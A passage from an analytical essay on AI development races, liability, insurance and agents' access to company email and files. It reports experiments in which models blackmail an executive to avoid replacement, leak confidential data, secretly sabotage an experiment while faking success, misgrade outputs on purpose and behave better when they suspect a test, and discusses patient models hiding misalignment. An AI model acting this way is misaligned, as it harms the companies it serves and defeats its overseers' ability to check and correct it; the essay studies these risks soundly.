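*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

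Suppose no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, where *n* is the number of teams, so the cut also costs it ε/*n* in extra risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives

*s* = μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

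With μ set to 1, the formulas for this case and two others give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

These races are more dangerous when there are more teams and more enmity between them. The danger falls as skill becomes more important, because cutting safety then gives a team less of an advantage. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill level, adding teams can reduce the danger.

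In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the outcome is worse when everyone knows every team's skill than when no one knows any team's skill. With that knowledge, a leader can be careful if it is far ahead, but it cuts safety if the second team is close. This result is awkward for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose policies depend on watching their rivals. However, the teams in the model can't make conditional promises, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that agreements could help real developers avoid the worst outcomes.

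The model's most important assumption is that the first team to finish wins everything. That could be true of an AI far more powerful than any other, but it describes office agents poorly, because Marta's company could buy one supplier's agent this year and another's next year. The model also represents safety as a single quantity that always slows a team down, but removing an unused permission may cause almost no delay.

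In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) modelled a race in which teams choose in every round whether to follow safety precautions (*Evolutionary game theory*, 2023). The researchers worked out when safe behaviour is best for everyone and, separately, when it spreads through the population. Regulation is useful where safe behaviour would be best but doesn't spread.

*Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) reports that, in this model, regulation that punishes all unsafe behaviour can suppress beneficial innovation in some races. Punishing unsafe behaviour only where there was a voluntary commitment to safety avoided this and still reduced unsafe behaviour considerably.

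It matters who suffers when something goes wrong. Armstrong and colleagues assume that a disaster is equally bad for every team. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) considers races for particular AI applications, where the risk falls more on individual developers or users. An agent that deletes one company's files fits the second case much better.

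### People playing the race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put pairs of human players in such a race and had them choose repeatedly between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward one step. Unsafe moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more immediately, but raised the chance of a setback if that player won or tied. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

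The data supported neither of the predictions the researchers had registered in advance. Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices.

The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 players and found that the most reliable predictor was the rival's previous move. In the fullest version of the analysis, when a player was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

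The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Players who were ahead tended to choose Unsafe less often, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The effect also depended on the player's choice in the previous round.

The experiment can't show how much unsafe behaviour competition causes, because every player had a rival and there was no comparison group of people developing alone. The setbacks also hurt only the player who took the risk, so nobody had to worry about harming others.

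But players were also more likely to switch to Safe after a rival chose it. If companies behave at all like these players, Anthropic's promises to match careful competitors could do some good.

### How worried experts are

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasoning and then revise. In late 2025, 272 experts helped rate 24 risks from AI. One was "competitive dynamics", in which developers or states rush AI out for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. Its average severity rating was 3.49 out of 5, which put it at the top of the list, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks.

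On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody took extra precautions. Catastrophes included events that caused more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With pragmatic, cost-effective precautions, the estimate fell to 7%.

This large drop may mean that experts consider racing relatively easy to reduce. But the survey described the precautions only briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. Saeri and colleagues also note that risks with high estimates have more room to fall. The estimates are opinions about rare events, and the panel was not independent of the research on races, because Han is one of the study's many co-authors, many of whom also took part as experts.

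The definition covers unsafe releases but does not specifically mention access to email or files. The study therefore supports the claim that competition encourages haste, but not that haste gives agents institutional knowledge.

### Making the careless firm pay

In the two-firm game, the most direct remedy is to make a firm that skips vetting liable for its rival's losses as well as its own. This raises its expected cost from 15 to 30. If the rival vets, skipping now yields 40 and vetting yields 50. If the rival skips, skipping yields 20 and vetting yields 30. Vetting is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. This holds as long as a firm that skips vetting must cover more than a third of its rival's loss.

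Holding companies liable in practice is harder. In a case like the Vercel breach, a court would have to divide the blame between Vercel and Context.ai. It may also be hard to claim compensation for some of the damage, such as the sales a rival loses when an incident makes customers nervous about agents in general.

A company may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Trout (2025) explains in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* that such firms have less reason to be careful. A small startup with access to hundreds of companies' email accounts could easily cause more damage than it could repay.

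In the game, even full liability doesn't stop firms from skipping vetting if incidents are rare enough. At a 5% chance of an incident, a firm that skips vetting alone gains 20 in market share and loses only 10 in expected damages. Both firms therefore skip it again and end up with 40 each instead of 50.

### Insurance

Insurance can weaken the incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for accidents. If an insurer charged both firms in the game the same premium, neither would pay more for skipping vetting. For insurance to help, the insurer has to check what each firm does and charge the careless one more.

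A well-informed insurer could also correct a firm's optimism. Suppose the firms are fully liable and one thinks its chance of an incident is 5% when it is really 15%. That firm would expect to pay 10, so it would skip vetting. An insurer that knew the true risk would charge it about 30, so vetting would be cheaper.

Trout thinks this could work for leading AI developers, partly because young companies with confident founders tend to underestimate catastrophic risks. He recommends requiring them to buy cover for catastrophes from a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly. He would not allow a developer to insure itself through its own subsidiary. Trout works for an AI insurance company, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, but he acknowledges that insurers sometimes encourage box-ticking or underprice risks to win customers.

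Trout's proposal would help less with most of the incidents described so far. He finds that insurance has less potential to improve safety for small risks and for accidents involving a firm's own products, because customers and the courts already punish firms for those. Insurers would also struggle to price coverage for office agents while surveys use different definitions of an incident.

### Customers who demand security

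Customers can change these incentives without a new law. If enough of them avoided suppliers that skipped vetting, the only firm to skip it might take 64 of the market instead of 70. Subtracting 15 for expected damage would leave it with 49, slightly less than the 50 it would get by vetting.

Some customers already apply this kind of pressure, which helps explain why OpenClaw's rivals advertised safer places to run an agent.

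This works best for safety that customers can see. A buyer can easily check whether an agent runs on a separate machine, but not whether the developer spent a day or a month testing the model. Many buyers also want broad access because it makes an agent more useful, and few have a reason to pay extra to protect strangers. For example, the Philadelphia police were not Anthropic's customers when Claude sent them a false tip.

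### Agreements between developers

Each firm in the game would gain 30 if both agreed to vet instead of both skipping it. But each could gain another 5 by breaking the agreement, so they need a way to catch cheating and a penalty larger than 5. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough. Such a system could include the reluctant rivals Karnofsky describes, who might never join a voluntary agreement.

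Agreements between competitors also create legal risks. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

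The suit draws attention to customers, whom the two-firm game leaves out, though it doesn't establish that any agreement existed. In the game, the market is always worth 100, so a delay never hurts customers. Real subscribers may get a worse product for longer, and companies could use safety as an excuse to compete less. An agreement to run the same security tests before release should be easier to defend than an agreement to hold back better models for a year.

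In November, most of the antitrust experts consulted for the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough to let developers share test results and warn one another about incidents, but it would probably not protect a joint pause. If courts accepted the subscribers' argument that public statements can amount to an agreement, even Anthropic's published promises to match its rivals might carry some legal risk.

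## What an agent learns from company email and files

The fourth step of the argument claims that if competition leads companies to give agents broad access early, the agents will gain useful institutional knowledge from it. Agents are already good at finding recorded facts, and the best ones can work out some things that the obvious record gets wrong. There is much less evidence that agents can predict how people in a real organisation would react.

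### The 2025 blackmail experiment

The best-known evidence comes from Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (June 2025). In its main experiment, a model played Alex, an agent that oversaw email at a fictional company. Alex could read all the company's messages and send its own without approval. From the messages, it learned that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was having an affair and planned to replace it with another AI system that afternoon.

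Many models threatened to expose the affair unless Kyle called off the replacement. Anthropic tested 16 models, running each one 100 times in each main version. In one version, the model was also told to serve American interests, which clashed with the company's new direction. A second version kept the replacement but removed this conflict, and a control version removed both. The table gives the blackmail rates for six of the models.

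| Model | Replacement and conflicting goal | Replacement only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | About 0% | 0% |

In the control, finding the secret was not enough to prompt blackmail. But a conflicting goal alone led all 16 models to leak confidential blueprints to a supposed rival company at least sometimes, even when the emails guaranteed that nobody would replace them. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage reduced its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

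The setting was very contrived. Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only option left. Colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, and the chief executive could not be reached. The important facts also sat close together, whereas a real mailbox might contain one such email among 100,000 dull ones. This may have led the models to expect that the facts were there to be used, and so to use them.

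These rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would blackmail someone at work, and Anthropic knew of no real case. But an artificial setting can also hide bad behaviour. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it called the situation real and in 6.5% of the runs where it called the situation a test.

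### The summer 2026 follow-up

A year later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four kinds of failure in newer models tested in new staged situations.

| Failure | Staged situation | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | A research agent objects to an experiment on an AI model | Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs and Kimi K2.6 in 1. Ten other models never did so secretly |
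| Helping with fraud | A founder wants to hide a $35,000 payment to himself | DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in 20 of 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in 1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none |
| Deliberate mislabelling | A model grades another model's refusal, and an honest grade would help train such refusals away | Five Claude models gave the wrong grade 62% to 86% of the time, and four models from other developers 1% to 14% |
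| Coaching a whistleblower | An agent believes its company is misreporting a safety result | Claude Opus 4.5 helped a hesitant employee raise the matter outside the company. Claude Opus 4.7 leaked information itself in 3 of 20 runs |

Readers can't use these results to rank the developers, because Lynch and colleagues were searching for failures and tailored their test scenarios to particular models. For instance, the mislabelling test used a Claude model's refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important.

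The original blackmail problem has improved, at least at Anthropic. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem mainly to safety training that was almost entirely chat, with no practice in using tools. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of good behaviour in very similar situations reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users on their own dilemmas, worked about as well.

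A good score on the old blackmail test can be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on situations similar to the test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Lynch and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signs of recognising a test.

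### Finding a secret and predicting a reaction

Both sets of experiments show that a model can find a damaging fact in the files it has access to and work out how to use it. In one 2026 run, a user wanted leverage over a fellow board member named Raj. Gemini 3.1 Pro found a restricted personnel note about an undisclosed relationship, then drafted a message that would look harmless to anyone else but remind Raj of what the user knew.

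In the sabotage experiment, Gemini read the team's Slack messages and reasoned that cancelling the job would alert the project lead, who would probably restart it. Instead, it swapped in a file that made the run do nothing while appearing to succeed. This was fairly good reasoning about how a team works, and much of the information Gemini used for it came from the chat history.

These people were fictional, and in 2025 Anthropic measured whether a model sent the threat, not whether the threat would have worked. A real Kyle might have confessed to his wife or called the IT department, and few companies would keep an agent that had just blackmailed an executive. In one run, Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to save itself by emailing news of the affair to every employee, which seems likely to get it switched off sooner. The models that leaked blueprints had no firm evidence that the request came from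 a rival company.

In the 2026 experiments, another AI model played the colleagues, partly from a script. Gemini's deception lasted until the project lead asked whether the run had used the approved files. A real project lead might have asked earlier or not at all, and the experiment can't show which.

### Recorded facts, patterns and unwritten knowledge

There are at least three kinds of institutional knowledge. A recorded fact, such as Kyle's affair, is in a document or database. A pattern emerges only from comparing many records. Unwritten knowledge exists only in people's heads. The examples in this table are invented.

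| Source | Recorded fact | Pattern across many records | What may stay unwritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | The finance director must approve payments above $50,000 | Her deputy actually answers, usually within ten minutes | Why she trusts the deputy |
| Code history | Who last changed the billing software | Changes made late on Fridays get little review | Engineers are afraid to touch one old module |
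| Customer records | A contract ends in June | Customers who report two outages in a month often leave | One customer always threatens to leave and never means it |
| Meeting transcripts | A manager promised a discount that isn't in the contract | The team drops any idea that one engineer dislikes | What two directors agreed in the corridor afterwards |

Marta's mailbox would mostly supply the first two kinds. She would not say in any single message which supplier she always forgives, but a few years of her replies would make it fairly obvious. Meeting transcripts are unusual because they turn speech into records. When a company starts transcribing its calls, its agents gain access to things that only the people on the call used to know.

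Much of what employees know is never written down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed that people can do things they can't readily put into words, and *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) applies this point to AI in organisations. *Hivemind* (2026) adds that employees are often too busy to explain what they know, remote teams have fewer informal conversations, and some people deliberately hide knowledge from colleagues. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), Lyu, Williams and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents, and they list lack of access to unwritten knowledge among the six main challenges.

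### Questions whose obvious answer is wrong

In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generated a fictional company with 2,500 sales deals, 3,000 support tickets and 3,506 recorded calls, then had agents answer questions about it using only its records. When the question or a company document stated every rule the agent needed, and the agent could run code, the four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of 27 questions correctly. Agents therefore have little trouble working with recorded facts.

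The researchers added eight questions for which the obvious record was misleading. One was what discount the company owed a customer for poor service. The contract showed none, but a salesperson had promised on a call to take off five percentage points for each month with an urgent support ticket, up to 15. To answer correctly, an agent had to find that promise and check the dates of the customer's tickets. Claude Fable 5.1 got 18 of 24 attempts right across the eight questions and GPT-6 Astra got 13, each with the better of two agent programs. The other four models got at most 6.

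Another of these questions resembles the newcomer's mistake in the argument's fifth step, forging an approval from a manager who left in the spring. The agent had to identify which contact had left a customer's company, although the sales system still showed recent activity for that person. Agents answered correctly in 21 of 36 attempts, the highest success rate for any question in the set. It helped that someone at the customer's company had mentioned the departure on a call.

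Without such a remark, agents succeeded in only 1 of 72 attempts at two questions. One was which of several renewal offers a customer had signed. The other was which engineer had the most work on the current product plan, when an abandoned plan was still in the system. The answers depended on small clues, such as which offer was still valid on the day of signing. The strongest agents searched less on these questions than on the others and never said they didn't know. Someone might well notice if a misaligned model relied on the wrong record with the same confidence.

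These results come from one artificial company, and nobody measured how well a person would do. Gruenbaum and colleagues compare the missing facts to what an employee learns in their first weeks on the job, and they propose giving agents a written record of these facts. The record would make an honest agent more useful, but a misaligned agent could also read it.

### How much company context helps

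Studies differ on how much agents gain from company documents. In *A/B Agent* (2026), an agent that proposed changes for a company to test on its users scored 21.4% lower without its store of past experience. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (2026) reports that agents in a simulated organisation completed about 50% fewer tasks after the researchers removed key documents. But a language model used those same documents to judge which tasks were complete, so some of the drop may reflect missing proof that the work was done.

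Company knowledge has sometimes given coding agents almost no benefit. *When Coding Agents Outpace Review* (2026) compared three ways of supplying fixed company knowledge on 28 tasks, and average scores changed by between −1.5 and +0.7 points. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) found no measurable effect on correctness in 288 runs, because the agents mostly failed for lack of programming skill rather than knowledge of the project.

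*PRAXIS* (2026) instead attributes failures to business rules and conventions that developers learn by working with the code. Letting an agent read and summarise the code helped only slightly. Having it first practise development work in the code, then reuse what it learned, gave a relative improvement of 16.7% over the best competing method. If the same is true of office work, an agent may learn more from doing a job for months than from reading every file once, which would make ongoing access more valuable than one-time access.

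Company context probably helps an agent most when it lacks a fact specific to that company. A plan to deceive the company would depend on many of these facts, such as who checks the invoices, so the weak results for programming are not very reassuring.

Agents also have to act on what they find, and many did so badly in tests with older models. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) tested eight model configurations on 206 email and office tasks. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of them, even though 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an error. It did well at sorting messages into folders but passed only 2 of 12 tasks that involved changing a calendar. The mailbox contained just 65 messages, so the volume of email can't explain the failures. *EnterpriseClawBench* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used tasks from real workplace sessions, and the best combination of model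 and software scored 0.663, well short of perfect.

### Stale, conflicting and missing documents

Company files are often out of date, as Amazon found when an AI tool took bad advice from an old wiki. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in 15,571 conversations between customer-support agents and simulated customers.

Missing information did the most damage in a test that compared several document faults. When the researchers deleted the decisive clauses from two rules, success rates fell by a median of 15 percentage points. One deleted clause named the team responsible for exporting audit logs. Without it, the agents should have left the field alone or asked a person, but agents from six of the seven builder models failed every such ticket. They sent the requests to a team that appeared only in a retired note and assured customers that the requests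 had reached the right team.

Conflicting documents did little harm when there were few of them and the old ones were clearly dated or labeled. Outdated rules were a serious problem at a simulated airline with more than 10,000 documents. Even when an agent had every current rule it needed, its success rate fell from about seven in ten to one in three once six or more outdated versions had accumulated.

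Real contradictions often aren't labeled as such. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026) simulates workplaces where colleagues correct one another across chats, emails, reports and slides, and the agents it tested struggled to work out which version was right at a given time. But some of these weaknesses are easy to fix. Coding agents tend to follow an outdated instruction file even when the code contradicts it. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that after one sentence was added telling agents to follow the code and point out inconsistencies, they reported the conflicts they found in all 160 runs.

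Agents also don't always apply the rules they have. Devanathan and colleagues found that in most failures, the agent already had the rule it needed. When customers who didn't qualify for a payment politely asked for an exception, about nine in ten agents paid them, despite having a rule against it on file. The same agents never followed a crude planted instruction to issue a $500 credit.

### Memory between sessions

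A model normally carries nothing over from one session to the next unless the software around it saves something. Without saved memory, Marta's agent would start each morning with nothing from the day before, but it could reread her whole mailbox in minutes. Gemini did something similar in the sabotage experiment, where it started with a minimal log and used Slack to reconstruct its own earlier objections and its colleagues' replies. Withholding memory may therefore achieve less than it seems to if the agent can still read the records.

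Saved memory makes an agent faster and can preserve information that company records don't contain. *Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent that answers employees' questions about 70,000 datasets, many of them confusingly similar. It draws on Slack, Google Docs and the note-taking app Notion, and can retrieve only data that the employee asking is allowed to see. When an employee corrects it, it offers to save the correction for that person or for everyone.

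In OpenAI's example, the agent without memory was still working on a question about ChatGPT's image generator after 22 minutes. With memory, it finished in 1 minute 22 seconds. OpenAI chose that example, so the usual gain is probably smaller. The corrections matter more for institutional knowledge, because they often record unwritten knowledge that only an experienced employee would have. In one case, the agent had to learn exactly how to pick out the data from a particular experiment.

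An agent could also learn by asking people. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Tacit Knowledge Discovery in Organizational Contexts* (2025) simulated an agent that gradually documents unwritten knowledge by engaging with an organisation's formal and informal networks. Real employees might be less forthcoming than simulated ones, but they routinely answer new colleagues' questions and may answer an agent's without hesitation.

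*Shared Organizational Memory for Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes agent memory as notes, earlier fixes and observations stored outside the model's weights. A company can therefore replace the model and keep the memory, so a stronger successor could start with its predecessors' permissions and everything they had saved. If several agents share this memory, each can also use what the others have learned.

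Old notes can also mislead an agent. It may remember that an engineer used a certain server three months ago and keep choosing that server after the company has stopped using it, as *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) explains. Putting the current fact at the top of the search results doesn't fully solve this, because the model may also see an outdated version further down. In *StaleBench* (2026), two set-ups that always returned the same top result still produced scores at least 29.5 points apart when the model couldn't see the dates.

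A company could delete an agent's notes before connecting a stronger model. The new model would lose the corrections employees had given the old one, but it could probably rebuild much of the rest if it could still read the mailbox and chat history.

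## Whether the race removes the buffer

The buffer is the period in which a dangerous model's plans may fail visibly because it knows too little. A dangerous model that inherits its predecessor's broad access and notes has no such period. Four intervals from the cases seem to show how much time organisations leave for checking.

| Case | Length | Starts when | Ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, internal agent use | 24 hours | The first usable version is ready | Anthropic's staff can use it in their agent tools |
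| Claude Mythos Preview, publication | 42 days | Internal use begins | Anthropic publishes the system card |
| The Pentagon's target | 30 days | A supplier releases a model to the public | The department deploys it |
| The Vercel employee's grant | No company review | The employee signs up for an AI tool | The employee clicks "Allow All" |

Strictly speaking, only the 24 hours is a vetting interval. The 42 days began after staff had the model, so they measure how long outsiders waited to learn about it. The 30 days is an official's target, which the department missed with Gemini 3.1 Pro. That count starts only after the supplier has finished its own tests. The Vercel employee approved an app and may not have known which model it used. Averaging these intervals or ranking the organisations by them would be meaningless.

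None of them is a buffer either, unless it came after D, the date when the model became capable of dangerous planning. Mythos Preview came closest to that capability, but nobody has shown that it could carry out a seriously harmful plan while people were trying to stop it.

### What the conclusion depends on

The buffer disappears whenever A, the date of broad access, comes before D, whatever the reason. The argument therefore doesn't depend on its first step, that competition shortens vetting. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists race dynamics among the things that make every AI risk worse, because they create pressure to deploy before adequate testing. But even without competition, an employee who wants help with some slides can give every future model access to a mailbox. The cause matters mainly for the remedy, since rivals may need an agreement to slow down, while an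 administrator can change a consent setting in an afternoon.

Competition among developers brings D forward, and competition among their customers brings A forward. A race among developers alone would lengthen the buffer, because models would improve faster than anyone connected them. The longer buffer would hardly be reassuring, because dangerous models would arrive sooner.

If agents get access early (the second step) and stronger models inherit it (the third), that is enough to remove the buffer. How much the loss matters depends on the fourth step, that access supplies institutional knowledge. There is good evidence that access supplies recorded facts, but little evidence that it helps models predict how people will react.

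The fifth step also has a weakness, because a misaligned model's ignorance exposes it only if it acts before it has learned enough. A patient model would behave well until it had gained access and read the files. Anthropic's argument that earlier models with bad aims would already have visibly failed assumes that those models were impatient.

### Why access may come first

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), published by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, makes one of the fullest arguments that access will keep growing. Stix and colleagues expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control once something goes wrong with it, such as misalignment or an ordinary malfunction.

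They expect the buffer to erode even if organisations start out careful. As models improve, restricting them means giving up more useful work, and an organisation that keeps its restrictions may fall behind others. People may also misjudge a system, or knowingly accept more risk to get more out of it. A very advanced system might even persuade them to grant more access, or find a way around the limits.

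This is a good argument that models will eventually have both capability and access, but it doesn't establish which comes first. Society could reach the same state after a buffer of ten years. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026), a survey of security research, comes closer to addressing the order by examining whether agents gain authority faster than their owners gain control. In the studies it covers, even moderate reasoning mistakes could have serious effects once an agent had broad access and weak controls. But these were ordinary errors, and none required a misaligned model.

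Access may also become hard to withdraw. If Marta's agent has handled supplier email for a year and the colleague who used to do it has left, switching the agent off when a new model arrives leaves suppliers without a reply. This seems likely to happen often, but none of the cases describes a company that wanted to withdraw an agent's access but depended on the agent too much to do so.

The fastest adopters may matter more than the average company. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, from the AI Futures Project, argues that the most aggressive users set the pace, and that the three groups to watch are AI developers, governments and armed forces. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI at least several times a week. These figures show how quickly people take up chatbots, but a doctor who types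 a treatment plan into ChatGPT has not given it the hospital's records. The figures do show people adopting AI without waiting for their institutions, as the Vercel employee did with an agent.

The argument is strongest for AI developers. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), also from Apollo Research, predicts that the most advanced systems will run first inside the companies that build them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains that access may be wider there because customers limit what sensitive data a supplier's model can reach, while a developer can let its own model study detailed records of user behavior and has competitive reasons to do so.

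Researchers tend to expect the same. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 people gave clear answers about what developers would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected developers to keep them internal, and only 20% expected a public release. The sample is small, but Anthropic's handling of Model 2 fits the most common answer.

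### Organisations that adopt slowly

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University think that AI will take decades to transform the economy. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that organisations change slowly, and most slowly where errors have serious consequences. They compiled about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, such as criminal risk assessment, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One more complex tool, for predicting sepsis, did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

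Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. They write that a system has to prove reliable in less critical work long before an organisation lets it make important decisions, and that one that badly misinterprets instructions would fail there. They also expect careless companies to do worse in the market. Cruise, which deployed self-driving cars aggressively, lost its licence and was closing down when they wrote, while the more cautious Waymo led the industry.

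Economic theory gives them some support. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that decides how much AI to deploy and how much to spend on security. If a breach would be very costly and better models come with more authority before controls are ready, an improvement in AI can lead the firm to deploy less of it, even after adjusting its security spending. But the model describes what is best for the firm as a whole, and the person clicking "Allow All" may be thinking only about their immediate work.

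Some companies are cautious about how long an agent works alone. According to alklaser's newsletter *The Optimistic Iconoclast*, a survey by Berkeley and IBM of 306 people who work with agents found that 68% of teams with agents in production allow at most ten steps before a person has to intervene. A step limit doesn't necessarily limit access, since an agent can search a whole mailbox in one step.

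The AI Futures Project replies that Narayanan and Kapoor looked only at the most conservative adopters. This is partly fair, since they exclude military AI from their analysis. They also wrote in 2025 that they had seen no haphazard rush by governments to adopt AI, but the following January Hegseth issued his memorandum, in which he demands speed for office work as well as combat.

A model that behaves well to win trust would also pass its trials in less critical work. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that AI can help detect it. They may be right, but then protection comes from detection rather than slow adoption.

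Their account of how AI improves may imply that there will be no buffer. They argue that much organisational knowledge is unwritten, so developers can't build systems for complex work entirely from a distance and have to improve them through use, in each sector and perhaps in each organisation. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, discusses what would follow if artificial general intelligence "can't be developed in an ivory tower". In that case, agents would spend years inside companies before they could plan well against them, though people would also have had years to learn how the agents behave.

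In a May 2026 post in their newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan stress that their slow-adoption argument is about jobs, and that attackers can cause harm without waiting for any organisation to adopt AI. They had human attackers in mind, but OpenAI's models also broke into Hugging Face's systems without Hugging Face having given them access.

### Warnings from weaker models

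Connecting weak models early can be a deliberate safety measure. A weak agent that deletes the wrong files does limited damage, and its owner learns what to fix before a stronger one arrives. On this view, a long buffer is bad, because a company that shut out every agent until 2028 and then connected the newest one would have no experience with agents.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, draw a similar conclusion from the 24-hour review. Because the review missed the worst behaviour, they want developers to rely more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated decisions about whether a model keeps its authorisation. They also point out that models increasingly recognise tests. In about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be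 in a test.

This approach works only if the failures of weak models help predict those of stronger ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI tested a version of this assumption in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. They estimated how often the newer model would misbehave, then compared the estimates with how often it did after release. Across four releases, they analysed about 1.3 million conversations.

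When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, its predictions of the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour were no better overall than assuming the previous model's rates. That assumption worked well because many of the rates were about the same in both models. One model's failures therefore seem to be a good guide to those of the next.

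Simulation is a less reliable guide to rare or unexpected failures. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would commit a form of cheating called calculator hacking 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute the error mostly to differences between the simulation and the real product. Their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about one reply in 33,000, and Anthropic found early versions of Mythos Preview hiding violations at less than a third of that rate. The main study also left out business customers, OpenAI's coding agent and conversations with attached files, where broad access matters most.

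A bigger jump in ability may bring a bigger change in behaviour. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview didn't start sabotaging research on its own. But when testers placed it partway through an act of sabotage, it continued twice as often as its predecessors did, usually covertly.

Weak models also get caught misbehaving partly because they are weak. If a developer trains away every failure it can see, the next model may be better behaved or just harder to catch. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored well on the old blackmail test but behaved worse in unfamiliar situations.

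Early use could even bring D forward. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) reports that models became better at planning when they were trained on outputs selected from the use of earlier models. Users' choices about which outputs to keep also act as a hidden reward, which may conflict with safety training. Gradual release can therefore provide warnings about risky development while also speeding it up.

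### What organisations did after incidents

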